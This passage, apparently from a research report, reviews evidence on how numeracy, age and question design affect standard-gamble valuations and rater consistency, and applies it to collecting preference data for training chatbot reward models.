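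Random error is probably not the only problem, because less numerate people also seem to read probabilities differently. Dieckmann describes an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which 46 people judged how risky it would be to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that 10 of every 100 similar patients commit an act of violence, and others read that 10% do. Highly numerate people gave similar ratings in both cases, but less numerate people saw less risk in the percentage. In another of their experiments, describing exam results as "20% incorrect" instead of "80% correct" changed less numerate people's opinion of students' work more than it changed highly numerate people's. An interviewer can describe the same gamble as a 90% chance of full health or a 10% chance of death, so the wording could shift less numerate people's answers in a consistent direction.

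Another reason to expect more trouble with a standard gamble than in the Danish experiment is that a standard gamble has to vary the probabilities. Andersson and colleagues kept every lottery at even odds partly because Dave and colleagues had found that people with low numeracy struggle with lists in which the probabilities change.

### Numeracy tests as a filter

A developer could give raters a numeracy test and use standard-gamble answers only from those who pass. A three-question test takes little time, and the self-rated version requires no arithmetic. Screening would probably raise the average quality of the answers, but the test is poor at predicting whether an individual rater's answers are valid. In the comparison of diseases, about a quarter of the women with perfect numeracy scores didn't give their most feared disease the lowest value.

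The filter would also exclude many people. Dieckmann cites a 1992 national survey estimating that about half of Americans had very basic quantitative skills at best. Numeracy tends to decline with age, so a strict filter would remove a larger share of older raters than of younger ones. Many of the people removed could still say which of two answers they preferred. In a 1999 study of 201 women by Woloshin and colleagues, which Dieckmann also reviews, less numerate women overestimated their chance of dying from breast cancer when they had to express it as a number out of 1,000. Numeracy made no difference to how they compared their risk with that of an average woman their age. So for some raters, we may be able to measure which of two things they rank higher even if we can't measure by how much.

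## Are older respondents measured less well?

Numeracy tends to decline with age, so if less numerate people give less valid answers, older people probably do too, on average. The size of the problem is hard to judge for standard gambles because most of the direct evidence comes from a research group at Stanford that questioned people aged 65 and over, without a younger comparison group. Experiments with money lotteries do compare young and old people, but their questions differ from standard gambles.

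### Standard gambles with older patients

In *Invariance and Inconsistency in Utility Ratings*, Stanford researchers Bravata, Nelson and colleagues (2005) had 400 health-plan members in Northern California value dependencies, singly and in eight combinations. A dependency means needing someone's help with an everyday activity such as bathing, dressing or eating. About 44% of respondents contradicted themselves at least once by valuing a combination above one of its parts, such as needing help with both bathing and dressing above needing help with bathing alone. Another 19% gave every state a value of 1, meaning they would accept no risk of death to avoid any of them, and 5% gave every state the same lower value. The remaining third gave varied answers with no contradictions.

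The test was strict, because a single contradiction was enough to fail it and eight combinations gave each person many chances to make one. A high failure rate isn't peculiar to old age either, since Yang and colleagues found a similar rate in their time trade-off interviews in China. For 69% of the people who contradicted themselves, the largest contradiction was within one standard deviation of the average values. Those contradictions could still be large, because the standard deviation for incontinence was about 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale.

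Some of these answers may not be mistakes. In *Simple counts of ADL dependencies do not adequately reflect older adults' preferences* (ADL stands for activities of daily living), Sims, Holmes and colleagues (2008) analysed answers from what appear to be the same 400 people and treated the odd orderings as preferences. Needing to be fed ranked below seven of the eight combinations. The general pattern held across age, gender and education. A person can reasonably prefer needing help with bathing and dressing to needing to be fed. It is harder to see why anyone would prefer needing help with both bathing and eating to needing help only with eating, unless they picture a different life in each case, such as one with a full-time carer.

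Identical answers can also reflect real preferences. In *Does Invariance Imply Error?*, Sims, Garber and Goldstein (2006) asked 578 older adults an extra question about being in a coma. Of these, 117 had given the same value to every single dependency. About 85% of the 117 valued the coma lower, so they were responding to the outcomes but saw little difference between the milder ones. Among the few who explained why they gave the coma the same value, some said they wouldn't risk death or could accept any condition, and three expressed confusion. The extra question distinguishes most of the 117 from people who give one answer to everything, but it doesn't prove that their values were accurate.

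Response time was a poor guide to the quality of answers. Bravata and colleagues found that people who gave every state a value of 1 tended to finish quickly, while those whose answers contradicted each other most took longer. A developer who discarded the fastest answers would therefore keep many of the most inconsistent ones.

Sims, Garber and Goldstein (2005), in *Does Education Really Matter?*, studied 371 outpatients with an average age of 74. The rate of contradictions didn't vary with education, but less educated people gave lower values, with correlations of about 0.12 to 0.18 for most states. Sims and colleagues concluded that less educated patients would take greater risks to avoid dependency, and that differences in understanding didn't explain this. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. Only 20 patients had left school before twelfth grade, too few to rule out a higher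 error rate. Random answers would also lower the values, since the averages were all above 0.50.

There is even less evidence on whether older people give the same answer twice. Sims, Garber and Goldstein (2005), in *Stability of ADL Utilities as Health Status of Older Adults Fluctuates*, questioned 126 outpatients again after a year. Average values changed by between 0.005 for bathing and 0.111 for walking. Individual answers could have changed much more than the averages, but the conference abstract doesn't include a correlation between each person's two answers. At least some of the change was probably genuine, because patients who had developed more medical conditions changed their values for the most severe states more than patients whose health had stayed the same.

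Health also explains much of the gap between age groups. Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues (1999), in *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences*, used standard gambles and time trade-offs with 17,707 adult outpatients. Older patients valued their current health less, mostly because it was worse, which is the difference a valid question should produce.

Cognitive impairment may matter more than age. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* (King, Tsevat and Roberts, 2009) tested 165 patients with cerebral aneurysms, who were in their early fifties on average. The 11 with impaired cognition gave gamble values about 0.23 lower than the others. Their values also varied more (standard deviation 0.39, compared with 0.21) and clustered near 0 and 1. Age had no detectable effect on the gamble values.

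King and colleagues suggest that the impaired patients may have valued their health less because it included the impairment, or may have misunderstood the question, or both. Eleven people are too few to tell, but the two clusters look more like misunderstanding. The interviewers alternated between high and low odds (the ping-pong method), so one wrong answer early could leave a patient stuck near one end of the scale. Interviewers recorded difficulty with at least one of the four valuation methods for 12% of all patients, but no more often for the impaired ones, so they may not notice when a respondent is confused.

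### Lotteries for money

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest comparison of age groups, with 1,182 members of a Dutch online panel. On each of 25 screens, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, with even odds. The price of a point in each account changed from screen to screen. No division was correct, but a person's choices could contradict each other. For example, someone might choose division A over division B on one screen, then choose B on another where A was available for less.

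The consistency score measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before all of a person's contradictions disappeared. A score of 1 means no contradictions. The average was 0.881, so the average participant in effect wasted about 12% of the budget. The table compares each age group with people under 35 who had similar education, income, occupation and household. It also shows the share of each group that logged in but quit before the end, calculated from the published breakdown of participants.

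| Age | Consistency score compared with under-35s | Quit after logging in |
|---|---|---|
| 16–34 | – | 3% |
| 35–49 | 1.6 points lower (not significant) | 7% |
| 50–64 | 5.2 points lower | 15% |
| 65 and over | 5.1 points lower | 27% |

The whole drop in consistency had appeared by the 50–64 group, so it isn't specific to people past retirement age. It was about twice the 2.6-point gap between people with high and low education. No attitude to risk can justify putting fewer points in the cheaper account than in the other, because both had the same chance of paying out and this choice always gave a worse lottery. When Choi and colleagues counted such choices as errors too, the gap for people over 65 grew to 8.1 points.

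The people who quit are a bigger worry. If they found the task hardest, the scores of the older people who stayed overstate how well older people do. Choi and colleagues tried to correct for this and got nearly the same results, but their correction assumes that how diligently someone answered earlier questionnaires is unrelated to how consistently they choose. That seems doubtful, because careful people may well answer more diligently and choose more consistently.

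*Like cognitive function, decision making across the life span* (Tymula, Belmaker and colleagues, 2013) found a similar decline in a smaller experiment with 135 healthy people aged 12 to 90. The Yale Daily News reported that participants aged 65 to 90 chose less consistently than younger adults. They also avoided risk more when choosing between gains and sought it more when choosing between losses. According to *Gambling and Aging*, a 2023 review, people in this age range earned 39% less from their decisions than those aged 21 to 25.

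The same review describes work by Mather and colleagues on the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a guaranteed outcome. The effect was stronger in older adults than in younger ones, making them more likely to take a sure gain and to gamble to avoid a sure loss. Every standard gamble includes a sure outcome, so this could bias older people's answers in either direction. An older rater who sees an adequate chatbot answer as a gain would demand better odds before giving it up, which raises the recorded value. One who sees it as a loss compared with the excellent answer would accept worse odds, which lowers the value.

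*Aging and loss decision making* reports the opposite pattern for losses, with older adults more risk averse than younger ones. Studies also disagree about whether older people respond less to probabilities. Chen, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Older adults process the probability of winning sooner but weigh it less*, found that they do, whereas Pachur et al. (2017) found older and younger adults similarly sensitive to differences in probability. If Chen and colleagues are right, older raters would need a larger change in the odds to offset the same difference between two answers, which would push their indifference probabilities towards the ends of the scale.

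### What could cause an age difference

Older people might answer differently because they misunderstand the question, understand it but make more mistakes when answering, have different preferences, or belong to a generation with less schooling. Each cause would produce a different pattern in the data.

If older people misunderstand the questions, they should fail ones with an obvious right answer, and their gamble values should not follow their own rankings of the outcomes. The age gap should also narrow after a good explanation, or when researchers compare people of equal numeracy. Some evidence supports a comprehension problem. Rolison, Wood and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective numeracy scale as a tool for assessing statistical numeracy*, tested 526 people aged 18 to 93 and found lower numeracy among older adults. A meta-analysis described by the Association for Psychological Science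 found the largest age differences in decisions that depend on learning in a new environment. A standard gamble states its odds, so there is less to learn, but the format is new to almost everyone.

Age seems to affect simple choices less. In *Everyday decision-making in later life*, Thaler, Büchel and colleagues (2026) asked 120 healthy people aged 50 to 90 to make twelve choices, such as which of two medicines to take, with relevant and irrelevant percentages attached to each option. Accuracy fell with age (a correlation of −0.36), but the average score was 10.9 out of 12. People with poor numeracy did well if they had high cognitive reserve, a measure of lifetime education, work and demanding leisure activities. Few participants had low reserve, so a typical group of older people would probably score lower. The score also measures only which option people picked, not how strongly they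 said they preferred it.

If older respondents understand the question but make slips, each person's answers should vary more from day to day, and the age gap should reverse when the interviewer starts from the other end of the scale. The low consistency scores in the Dutch experiment fit this explanation, although confusion could produce them too. Mistakes can also look like risk aversion. *Cognitive Decline Is Associated with Risk Aversion and Temporal Discounting* reports a link between cognitive decline and risk aversion in older people without dementia. Andersson and colleagues showed with their two lists of lotteries that the layout of the choices can produce such a link.

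If the age difference reflects real preferences rather than measurement error, older people's answers should be as repeatable and free of contradictions as anyone else's, and should differ from younger people's mainly on particular outcomes. They should also differ in the same direction when the question contains no lottery. *Preferences for health-related quality of life* (Alabbad, Cochrane and Mitchell, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of how age affects the values people give to health states. Older people gave lower values in 13 studies and higher values in 8, and the other 7 found no consistent relationship. Seven of the 13 used data from the same British survey, so the evidence for lower values is weaker than the count suggests. The two studies that examined specific problems, both based on that survey, found that older people gave more weight to losing the ability to wash, dress or move about.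 This looks like a preference shaped by experience, or by the prospect of needing care soon.

People often suggest that older respondents care less about the future because they have fewer years left. That matters less for a standard gamble than for a time trade-off, which 27 of the 28 studies used. Suppose a person expects to live T more years and values each year with a condition at q, compared with 1 for a year in full health. In a standard gamble against death, the person is indifferent when

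q × T = p × T

so p equals q however many years are left. Now offer a time trade-off over ten years to a woman of 88 who expects to live six. If q is 0.9, she values the ten years on offer as 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 years in full health, and the researcher records 5.4/10, or 0.54. She has given up four years she never expected to have. Age differences in time trade-offs may therefore not appear in gambles at all.

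A generational effect would disappear among people with the same schooling and would follow year of birth rather than age. Education doesn't seem to explain all of the age gaps, since those in the Dutch experiment and in Thaler and colleagues' study remained after adjusting for it. Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life*, also found lower time trade-off values among the oldest respondents after adjusting for education, health and experience of serious illness. But years of schooling are a crude measure of what a generation learned or how used it is to computers.

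Following the same people over time would be a better test. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* comes closest, with 420 people without dementia whose cognition researchers had tracked for an average of 5.5 years. Those whose cognition had declined faster made poorer decisions than people of the same age, education and starting ability. This is good evidence that ageing itself plays a part, although the analysis measured each person's decision-making only once. However, Kariv and Silverman (2015), in *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages*, found that poor health didn't explain older people's inconsistency with money, and that the inconsistency seemed distinct from other forms of cognitive decline. For money lotteries, declining ability is a more likely cause than different tastes, but nobody has separated the causes for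 standard gambles.

### When the same values give different answers

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. Without it, a developer can mistake a difference in how people answer for a difference in what they want.

Suppose older and younger raters assign the same values to the answers to the paracetamol question: 0 for the dangerous answer, 0.20 for a confusing one, 0.50 for a vague one, 0.80 for the adequate one and 1 for the excellent one. Everyone understands the gamble, but younger raters weigh losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, while older raters, who are more attached to the sure outcome, weigh them three times as heavily. The loss-aversion formula, p = λu / (λu + 1 − u), gives the answers in the two middle columns. The last column also replaces 16% of the older raters' answers with random numbers between 0 and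 1.

| True value for both groups | Younger raters' answer | Older raters' answer | Older raters' average with 16% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The adequate answer scored 0.86 among younger raters, which implies that the step from dangerous to adequate is 6 times as large as the step from adequate to excellent. It scored 0.92 among older raters, which implies a ratio of 12. A developer would probably conclude that older people care twice as much about avoiding a dangerous answer, although both groups actually put the ratio at 4.

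Random answers make the problem harder to see because they lower the older group's average for the adequate answer to 0.86, the same as the younger group's. A developer who checked only that answer would conclude that the question works equally well at all ages, although two different errors have cancelled out. The groups' averages for the confusing and vague answers would still differ.

If older raters give higher answers to the medical question, also asking them about birthday messages would help to identify the cause. Extra loss aversion would raise their answers about clumsy and charming messages too, whereas a stronger fear of liver damage would affect only the medical question. Statistical tests of invariance rely on such comparisons across many questions.

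### Age as a reason to exclude raters

Excluding everyone over 65 would be a crude way to avoid these difficulties, because age only weakly predicts how well a particular person will answer. In the Dutch experiment, age, sex, education, income, occupation and household together explained only about 7% of the variation in consistency scores. The gap between people over 65 and people under 35 was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen older person would score higher than a randomly chosen younger one about four times in ten. A developer would also have to set the age limit at 50 to remove the less consistent groups.

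The abilities behind good decisions don't all decline together. Bruine de Bruin (2018) distinguishes deliberation, experience, emotion regulation and motivation, and notes that older people do worse than younger people on some decision tasks but as well or better on others. Older people also differ widely from one another. The women in Woloshin and colleagues' study were all 50 or older, and their time trade-off answers differed a lot with numeracy.

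Testing the relevant skill directly would be fairer and probably more accurate. Rolison and colleagues found that people aged 70 and over can judge their own numeracy reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.51 between self-ratings and test results. Self-ratings also spare them an arithmetic test, which many find stressful. Screening for cognitive impairment takes more effort, since the test King and colleagues used requires five to ten minutes face to face. They also warn that excluding impaired people would leave a substantial part of the public out of any estimate of society's preferences.

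An age limit on raters would cause a similar problem for a chatbot. Older users may care more than younger ones about answers that affect their mobility or their ability to look after themselves, and a reward model can't learn this from the ratings of people in their thirties. Even without a limit, a developer may lose many older raters. More than a quarter of the Dutch participants over 65 who started the experiment gave up, so the developer needs to record who drops out as well as who answers badly.

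## What evidence would show that an answer is invalid?

A developer needs a way to recognise bad answers before recording who gives them. Researchers look for a mismatch between an answer and something else the rater did, ideally one that no preference could explain, but few mismatches are that clear. Dewitt, Fischhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Exclusion criteria as measurements I*, compared ten common rules for discarding survey responses and found that a rule's effects didn't always match the reasons researchers give for using it.

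The table lists eight tests, roughly in order of how strongly a failure counts against the answer itself.

| Test | Result that counts against the answer | Innocent explanation | What to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated option | Taking a 70% chance of the better outcome over a 90% chance | A slip | The answer, or the respondent after several failures |
| Order of acceptance | Refusing good odds, then accepting much worse ones | Wavering near indifference, or learning | The answer, usually the earlier one |
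| Own ranking | Giving the preferred outcome a lower value | A near tie, or a mistaken ranking | One of the two answers |
| Comprehension | Misdescribing what the gamble offers | A badly worded check | The respondent's answers up to that point |
| Repetition | A very different answer to the same question | A close call, or a change of mind | The respondent, or the question if many people do it |
| Direct and chained values | Two values for the same outcome | Loss aversion | The question |
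| Held-out choices | Values that fail to predict other choices | A different kind of decision | The question, or the theory used to score it |
| Differential item functioning | Groups that otherwise answer alike differ on one gamble | A real difference in preference | Comparisons between groups |

### Choices that no preference explains

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If a rater prefers an excellent answer about paracetamol to a dangerous one, a 90% chance of the excellent answer, with the dangerous one otherwise, dominates a 70% chance, so the rater should choose it. Neither risk aversion nor loss aversion is a reason to choose the 70% chance.

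However, even attentive raters make mistakes. If they get 3% of such questions wrong and each rater answers five, about 14% of attentive raters will fail at least one, but fewer than 1% will fail at least two. A rater who answers by tossing a coin will fail at least two 81% of the time. A single failure is therefore a good reason to discard that answer but not to exclude the rater, while two failures in five are strong evidence that the rater is inattentive. Asking raters to rank the outcomes first also helps, because a rater may prefer the outcome that the researcher assumed was worse.

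A rater who keeps the adequate answer when the lottery has a 90% chance of success, but gives it up for a 40% chance, has in effect chosen the worse lottery. The size of the reversal matters, because someone whose indifference probability is about 0.80 could easily refuse at 0.85 and accept at 0.75 a minute later. A drop from 0.90 to 0.40 is too large to explain this way, but the rater may have misunderstood the early questions and worked out the format by the later ones. In that case the later answers are worth keeping.

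### Contradicted rankings

If a rater ranks a vague answer above a confusing one but gives the confusing one a higher gamble value, at least one of the two judgments is wrong, and it may be the ranking. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a 2020 study in Lebanon, interviewers asked 21 people to rank a set of health states twice, three to four weeks apart. Six of them reversed the order of the two worst states. Gamble values that contradicted one of their rankings could have agreed with the other.

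Some people still contradict themselves when the lottery is removed. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, a Korean survey of 407 people, 125 gave inconsistent answers to the standard gamble and 84 gave inconsistent answers on a visual analogue scale, where they only had to mark a line. *Inconsistency and health state valuations* (Dolan and Kind, 1996) attributes inconsistency to the descriptions of the health states and the way researchers give the questionnaire, as well as to the respondents.

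Noise alone can make people's choices disagree with their valuations. Someone who slightly prefers the safer of two lotteries might choose it 80% of the time but give it the higher value only 60% of the time, because stating a value is harder. A researcher who compared the two percentages would see a change in preference where there was none. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of percentages are possible if preferences are stable, then checks 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions, only 20% of these experiments differed from the possible combinations by more than chance.

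With data that link each person's choices to the same person's valuations, however, O'Donoghue and colleagues reject stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves. The rejections could also mean that this assumption is wrong. The deviations had no consistent direction overall, but when the choice was between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, as in a standard gamble, people tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations. A rater's yes-or-no choices and stated indifference probability may therefore differ by more than random error, and discarding the raters whose answers disagree wouldn't reveal which kind of answer was right.

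### What a comprehension question can establish

A typical check is to ask raters how many of 100 people who take the gamble would get the worse outcome. A wrong reply casts doubt on all the rater's answers so far, unless the check was badly worded. A correct reply is weaker evidence, since it doesn't show that the rater understands indifference.

A better check is to ask raters about choices that follow from their own answers. A rater who answered 90% should say they would take the lottery at 95% and refuse it at 80%. Someone who meant 90% as a mark out of 100 would probably not know how to reply, or would reply wrongly.

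Interviews can also show how people arrive at their answers. In *Responses to Standard Gambles: Are Preferences "Well Constructed"?* (Baker and Robinson, 2004), people thought aloud while valuing health states connected with high blood pressure, stroke and heart disease. Their answers were generally well considered, and they made complicated trade-offs before reaching a point of indifference. This is some of the best direct evidence that people can answer a standard gamble as intended, but an interviewer was present, and paid raters working through many prompts may take less care.

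### Refusing every gamble that includes death

It is often reasonable for respondents to refuse every gamble in which they might die, even though this looks like a failure to engage with the question. In the choice list that Robinson and colleagues used, the smallest nonzero risk of death was 10%, so a person who refused every gamble with a risk of death may have valued the sure outcome at more than 0.90.

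Adding smaller risks to the list doesn't settle whether a refusal is invalid. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of immediate death shortens life by about five months on average. A person with mild arthritis in one hand could sensibly decide that a cure isn't worth that loss. At a risk of one in a million, the average loss is 21 minutes, and refusing a cure for a serious illness to avoid that loss is hard to explain by weighing years of life. But a parent of young children may refuse any avoidable risk of leaving them, and others object to gambling with life on religious grounds.

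Such a person breaks the continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because no probability short of certainty makes the two options equal. The refusal validly expresses the person's view, but it can't be converted into a utility. Recording it as 1 would imply that the illness is as good as full health, which the person would surely deny.

Researchers can keep these respondents without treating their refusals as numbers. *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, a time trade-off study, set aside 317 of 2,001 people who refused to give up any length of life, and later used their answers to adjust the results. It excluded most of the others for reasons such as giving all five health states the same value or answering too quickly and inconsistently. In a standard gamble, the interviewer can also replace death with a bad outcome that isn't fatal. If the person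 then gives different answers for different outcomes, they probably refused earlier because they objected to the risk of death.

### Asking the same question again

People often change their answers for good reasons, so repeating a question is an imperfect way to find careless raters. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked people in 2007 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and asked them again in 2009. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), 41% of the 3,712 people who answered both times chose a different one of the four options the second time. Some of them had presumably changed their minds because of the financial crisis between the two surveys.

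Raters also change their answers when the options are close. If a rater picks the better of two similar responses 62% of the time, two picks will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). That inconsistency is accurate evidence of a weak preference. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated choices about which patient should receive priority and found that people were less consistent on the scenarios designed to be controversial. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also found that answers were less stable on difficult scenarios, and that participants agreed with each other less on them. A developer who discards every item with unstable answers will therefore discard mostly difficult items.

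The largest body of retest evidence concerns attitudes to risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, most of which involve choosing between lotteries or similar gambles. The stability of the behavioural measures showed no clear trend with age, which gives little support to the idea that older people's lottery answers are unusually unstable.

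The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 and a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 measured exactly the same thing, their correlation would be about √(0.25 × 0.61), or 0.39. The actual correlations between different types of measure were about 0.1 or lower, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. People seem to have different attitudes to risk in different tasks, so using a rater's risk attitude in money gambles to correct their answers to chatbot gambles could introduce new errors.

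These figures don't directly show how reliable standard gambles are, because gambles measure the value of an outcome as well as an attitude to risk. In the Lebanese study, repeated gamble values had an intraclass correlation of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the calculation pooled values for mild and severe health states, and nearly everyone will rate a mild state higher both times, so the score probably overstates individuals' reliability.

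*Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* compared people's answers within each health state instead. For the two states that 83 adolescents valued by standard gamble, the rank correlations between the first and second surveys were 0.37 and 0.25. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.37 means that any two adolescents' answers were in the same order in both surveys about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were about as low for the time trade-off and the visual analogue scale.

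Averages are much steadier than individual answers. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports an experiment in which 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice. The share choosing each lottery hardly changed, although more than 30% of people switched in 48 of the pairs. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* retested a health-valuation method that doesn't use lotteries. Agreement was mostly poor for individuals, but the pooled values differed by only 0.004 on average. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how the public values health gains, argues that decision-makers should care more about whether repeating the study would give the same overall result than about whether each respondent is consistent. That argument doesn't support training a reward model on one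 gamble per prompt.

### Contradictory ratings of chatbot answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the same reasoning to AI training data. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
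- A measurement artifact comes from carelessness or a faulty task.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, though it may still be unsettled.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, and repairing the task or screening the annotators where answers are artifacts. Only genuine preferences are suitable for training without these precautions.

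The same person sometimes gives similar items scores that are at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

Both percentages probably overstate the inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical chatbot answers, and different answers can deserve different scores. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, four of which Ghafouri and colleagues thought should get different scores. By the scoring rules in their appendix, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction in about 106 of the 392 responses to those four pairs. The other three pairs are a fairer test because each made the same request in different words, and the scores still differed by more than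 15 points in 29% of responses and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in other words.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including an exchange of greetings that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four were artifacts and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset, because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own opinion of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, which helps explain why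 every inconsistent greeting counted as a non-attitude.

Their best-known result, from simulated panels of five people, is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half shifts the verdicts towards "harmful".

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is questionable, though. It compares how much a person's scores vary across prompts on one theme with how much they vary across prompts chosen at random. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will look less consistent than one who gives them all 100, so the filter may have removed some of the more discriminating annotators. The simulation also lacked a comparison with a randomly chosen half of the annotators,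 and verdicts changed for 11 prompts even when the panels contained only the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Personal traits did little to predict which annotators would be inconsistent. In a model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, the estimated effects of age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures were all close to zero. But with so few people, the estimate for age is imprecise, and annotators 40 years apart could still differ in consistency by nearly one standard deviation. The published list of traits doesn't include numeracy, which the health studies give the most reason to worry about.

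All of this evidence comes from ratings, which differ from gambles in ways that could make either method worse. A person who scores the same answer 87 and later 54 may just be using the scale differently, and a gamble's fixed anchors should reduce that problem. On the other hand, raters don't have to understand probabilities to give a score. The finding about non-attitudes carries over best. If someone has no view about which of two greetings is better, a standard gamble will still produce an indifference probability, and reporting it to two decimal places will make it look more meaningful than it is.

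Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch people who answer at random, but not enough for finer judgements. If an annotator's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80%, a test with 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### When the question is at fault

Mismatches between direct and chained values are evidence against the method when they regularly go in the same direction. Oliver found that chained values were higher than direct ones when a new outcome replaced the worse one in the gamble, and he notes that earlier health studies had often found the same pattern. Loss aversion could explain it. If most respondents err in the same direction, excluding those with the largest errors won't fix the question. The mismatch also doesn't show whether the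 direct value or the chained value is closer to the truth.

Brazier and Dolan found a similar problem when they compared two versions of the standard gamble. The versions gave significantly different values, and the order in which people answered them mattered too. When asked for reasons, people gave replies that suggested the method itself had influenced them. So respondents may pass every check within one version and still give answers that depend on which version they saw.

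### Predicting other choices

Gamble values are supposed to describe what a person wants, so they should predict choices that the researcher didn't use to calculate them. This test is the closest to what a developer needs. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, ran a small version of it with 15 members of their laboratory.

Participants planned their moves in a five-step game with four levels, in which higher levels paid more. At each step they could take a safe payment, take double that payment with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a 1 in 3 chance of moving up. They also answered eight standard-gamble questions, each time stating what chance of winning €5,000 (otherwise nothing) they would find as good as a sure amount between €10 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli drew a utility curve through each person's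 answers and calculated what percentage of the best achievable expected utility the person's moves would lose if the curve were right. A loss of 0% means the moves fit the curve perfectly.

| Utility curve | Average misfit |
|---|---|
| Square root of the money (averse to risk) | 13% |
| The participant's own gamble answers | 22% |
| Straight line (indifferent to risk) | 28% |
| Square of the money (attracted to risk) | 45% |

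The gamble answers contained some information, since they fitted better than the straight line for 10 participants and worse for only three. But a single square-root curve for everyone fitted better on average than people's own answers. Lazzati and Metelli write that the curve fitted better for every participant, although their table shows the gamble answers fitting better for two people and equally well for a third.

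Several explanations could account for the poor result without blaming the participants. Planning five moves is harder than making one choice, so people may have played the game badly by their own standards. The gambles were also awkward, because someone indifferent to risk would have to answer 0.6% for a sure €30. The score also favours curves that flatten out early. If a curve rose almost to its maximum with the first euro, nearly any plan that earned money would score close to perfect. A fairer test would count how many new choices each curve predicts correctly.

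### The same question in different groups

The consistency tests all miss an annotator who always interprets a question in the same unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each person could still give the same answers every time.

Such misreadings can show up as differential item functioning, which means that people who are alike in what a set of questions measures answer one of the questions differently depending on their group. Suppose a developer selects older and younger raters whose answers to 19 other gambles have the same average. If the older raters then average 0.92 on the paracetamol gamble and the younger ones 0.80, the two groups are responding differently to something about that gamble. The wording may be the cause, but older people, who take more medicines,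 may also care more about dosage errors, which is the kind of preference the developer wants to learn. Interviews with a few raters from each group would help to distinguish these explanations.

If stronger loss aversion raises older raters' answers to all 20 gambles by a similar amount, matching raters on the other 19 won't detect the difference. Detecting it requires a comparison from outside the set, such as choices that involve no risk. A difference found by either method is a reason to distrust comparisons between the groups, but it is very weak evidence about any one rater.

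### One rater's eight answers

Ruth, an invented rater, has ranked five answers to the paracetamol question from best to worst: excellent, adequate, vague, confusing, dangerous. She got one comprehension question wrong at first and right at the second attempt. Her eight answers are:

1. Offered a 90% or a 70% chance of the excellent answer, with the dangerous one otherwise, she takes the 90%.
2. She values the adequate answer at 0.95 in a gamble between excellent and dangerous.
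3. She values the vague answer at 0.70 in the same kind of gamble.
4. She values the confusing answer at 0.75.
5. In a chained gamble between excellent and vague, her indifference probability for the adequate answer is 0.90.
6. Offered the confusing answer for certain or a lottery with a 60% chance of excellent and a 40% chance of dangerous, she takes the lottery.
7. A week later, she values the adequate answer at 0.92.
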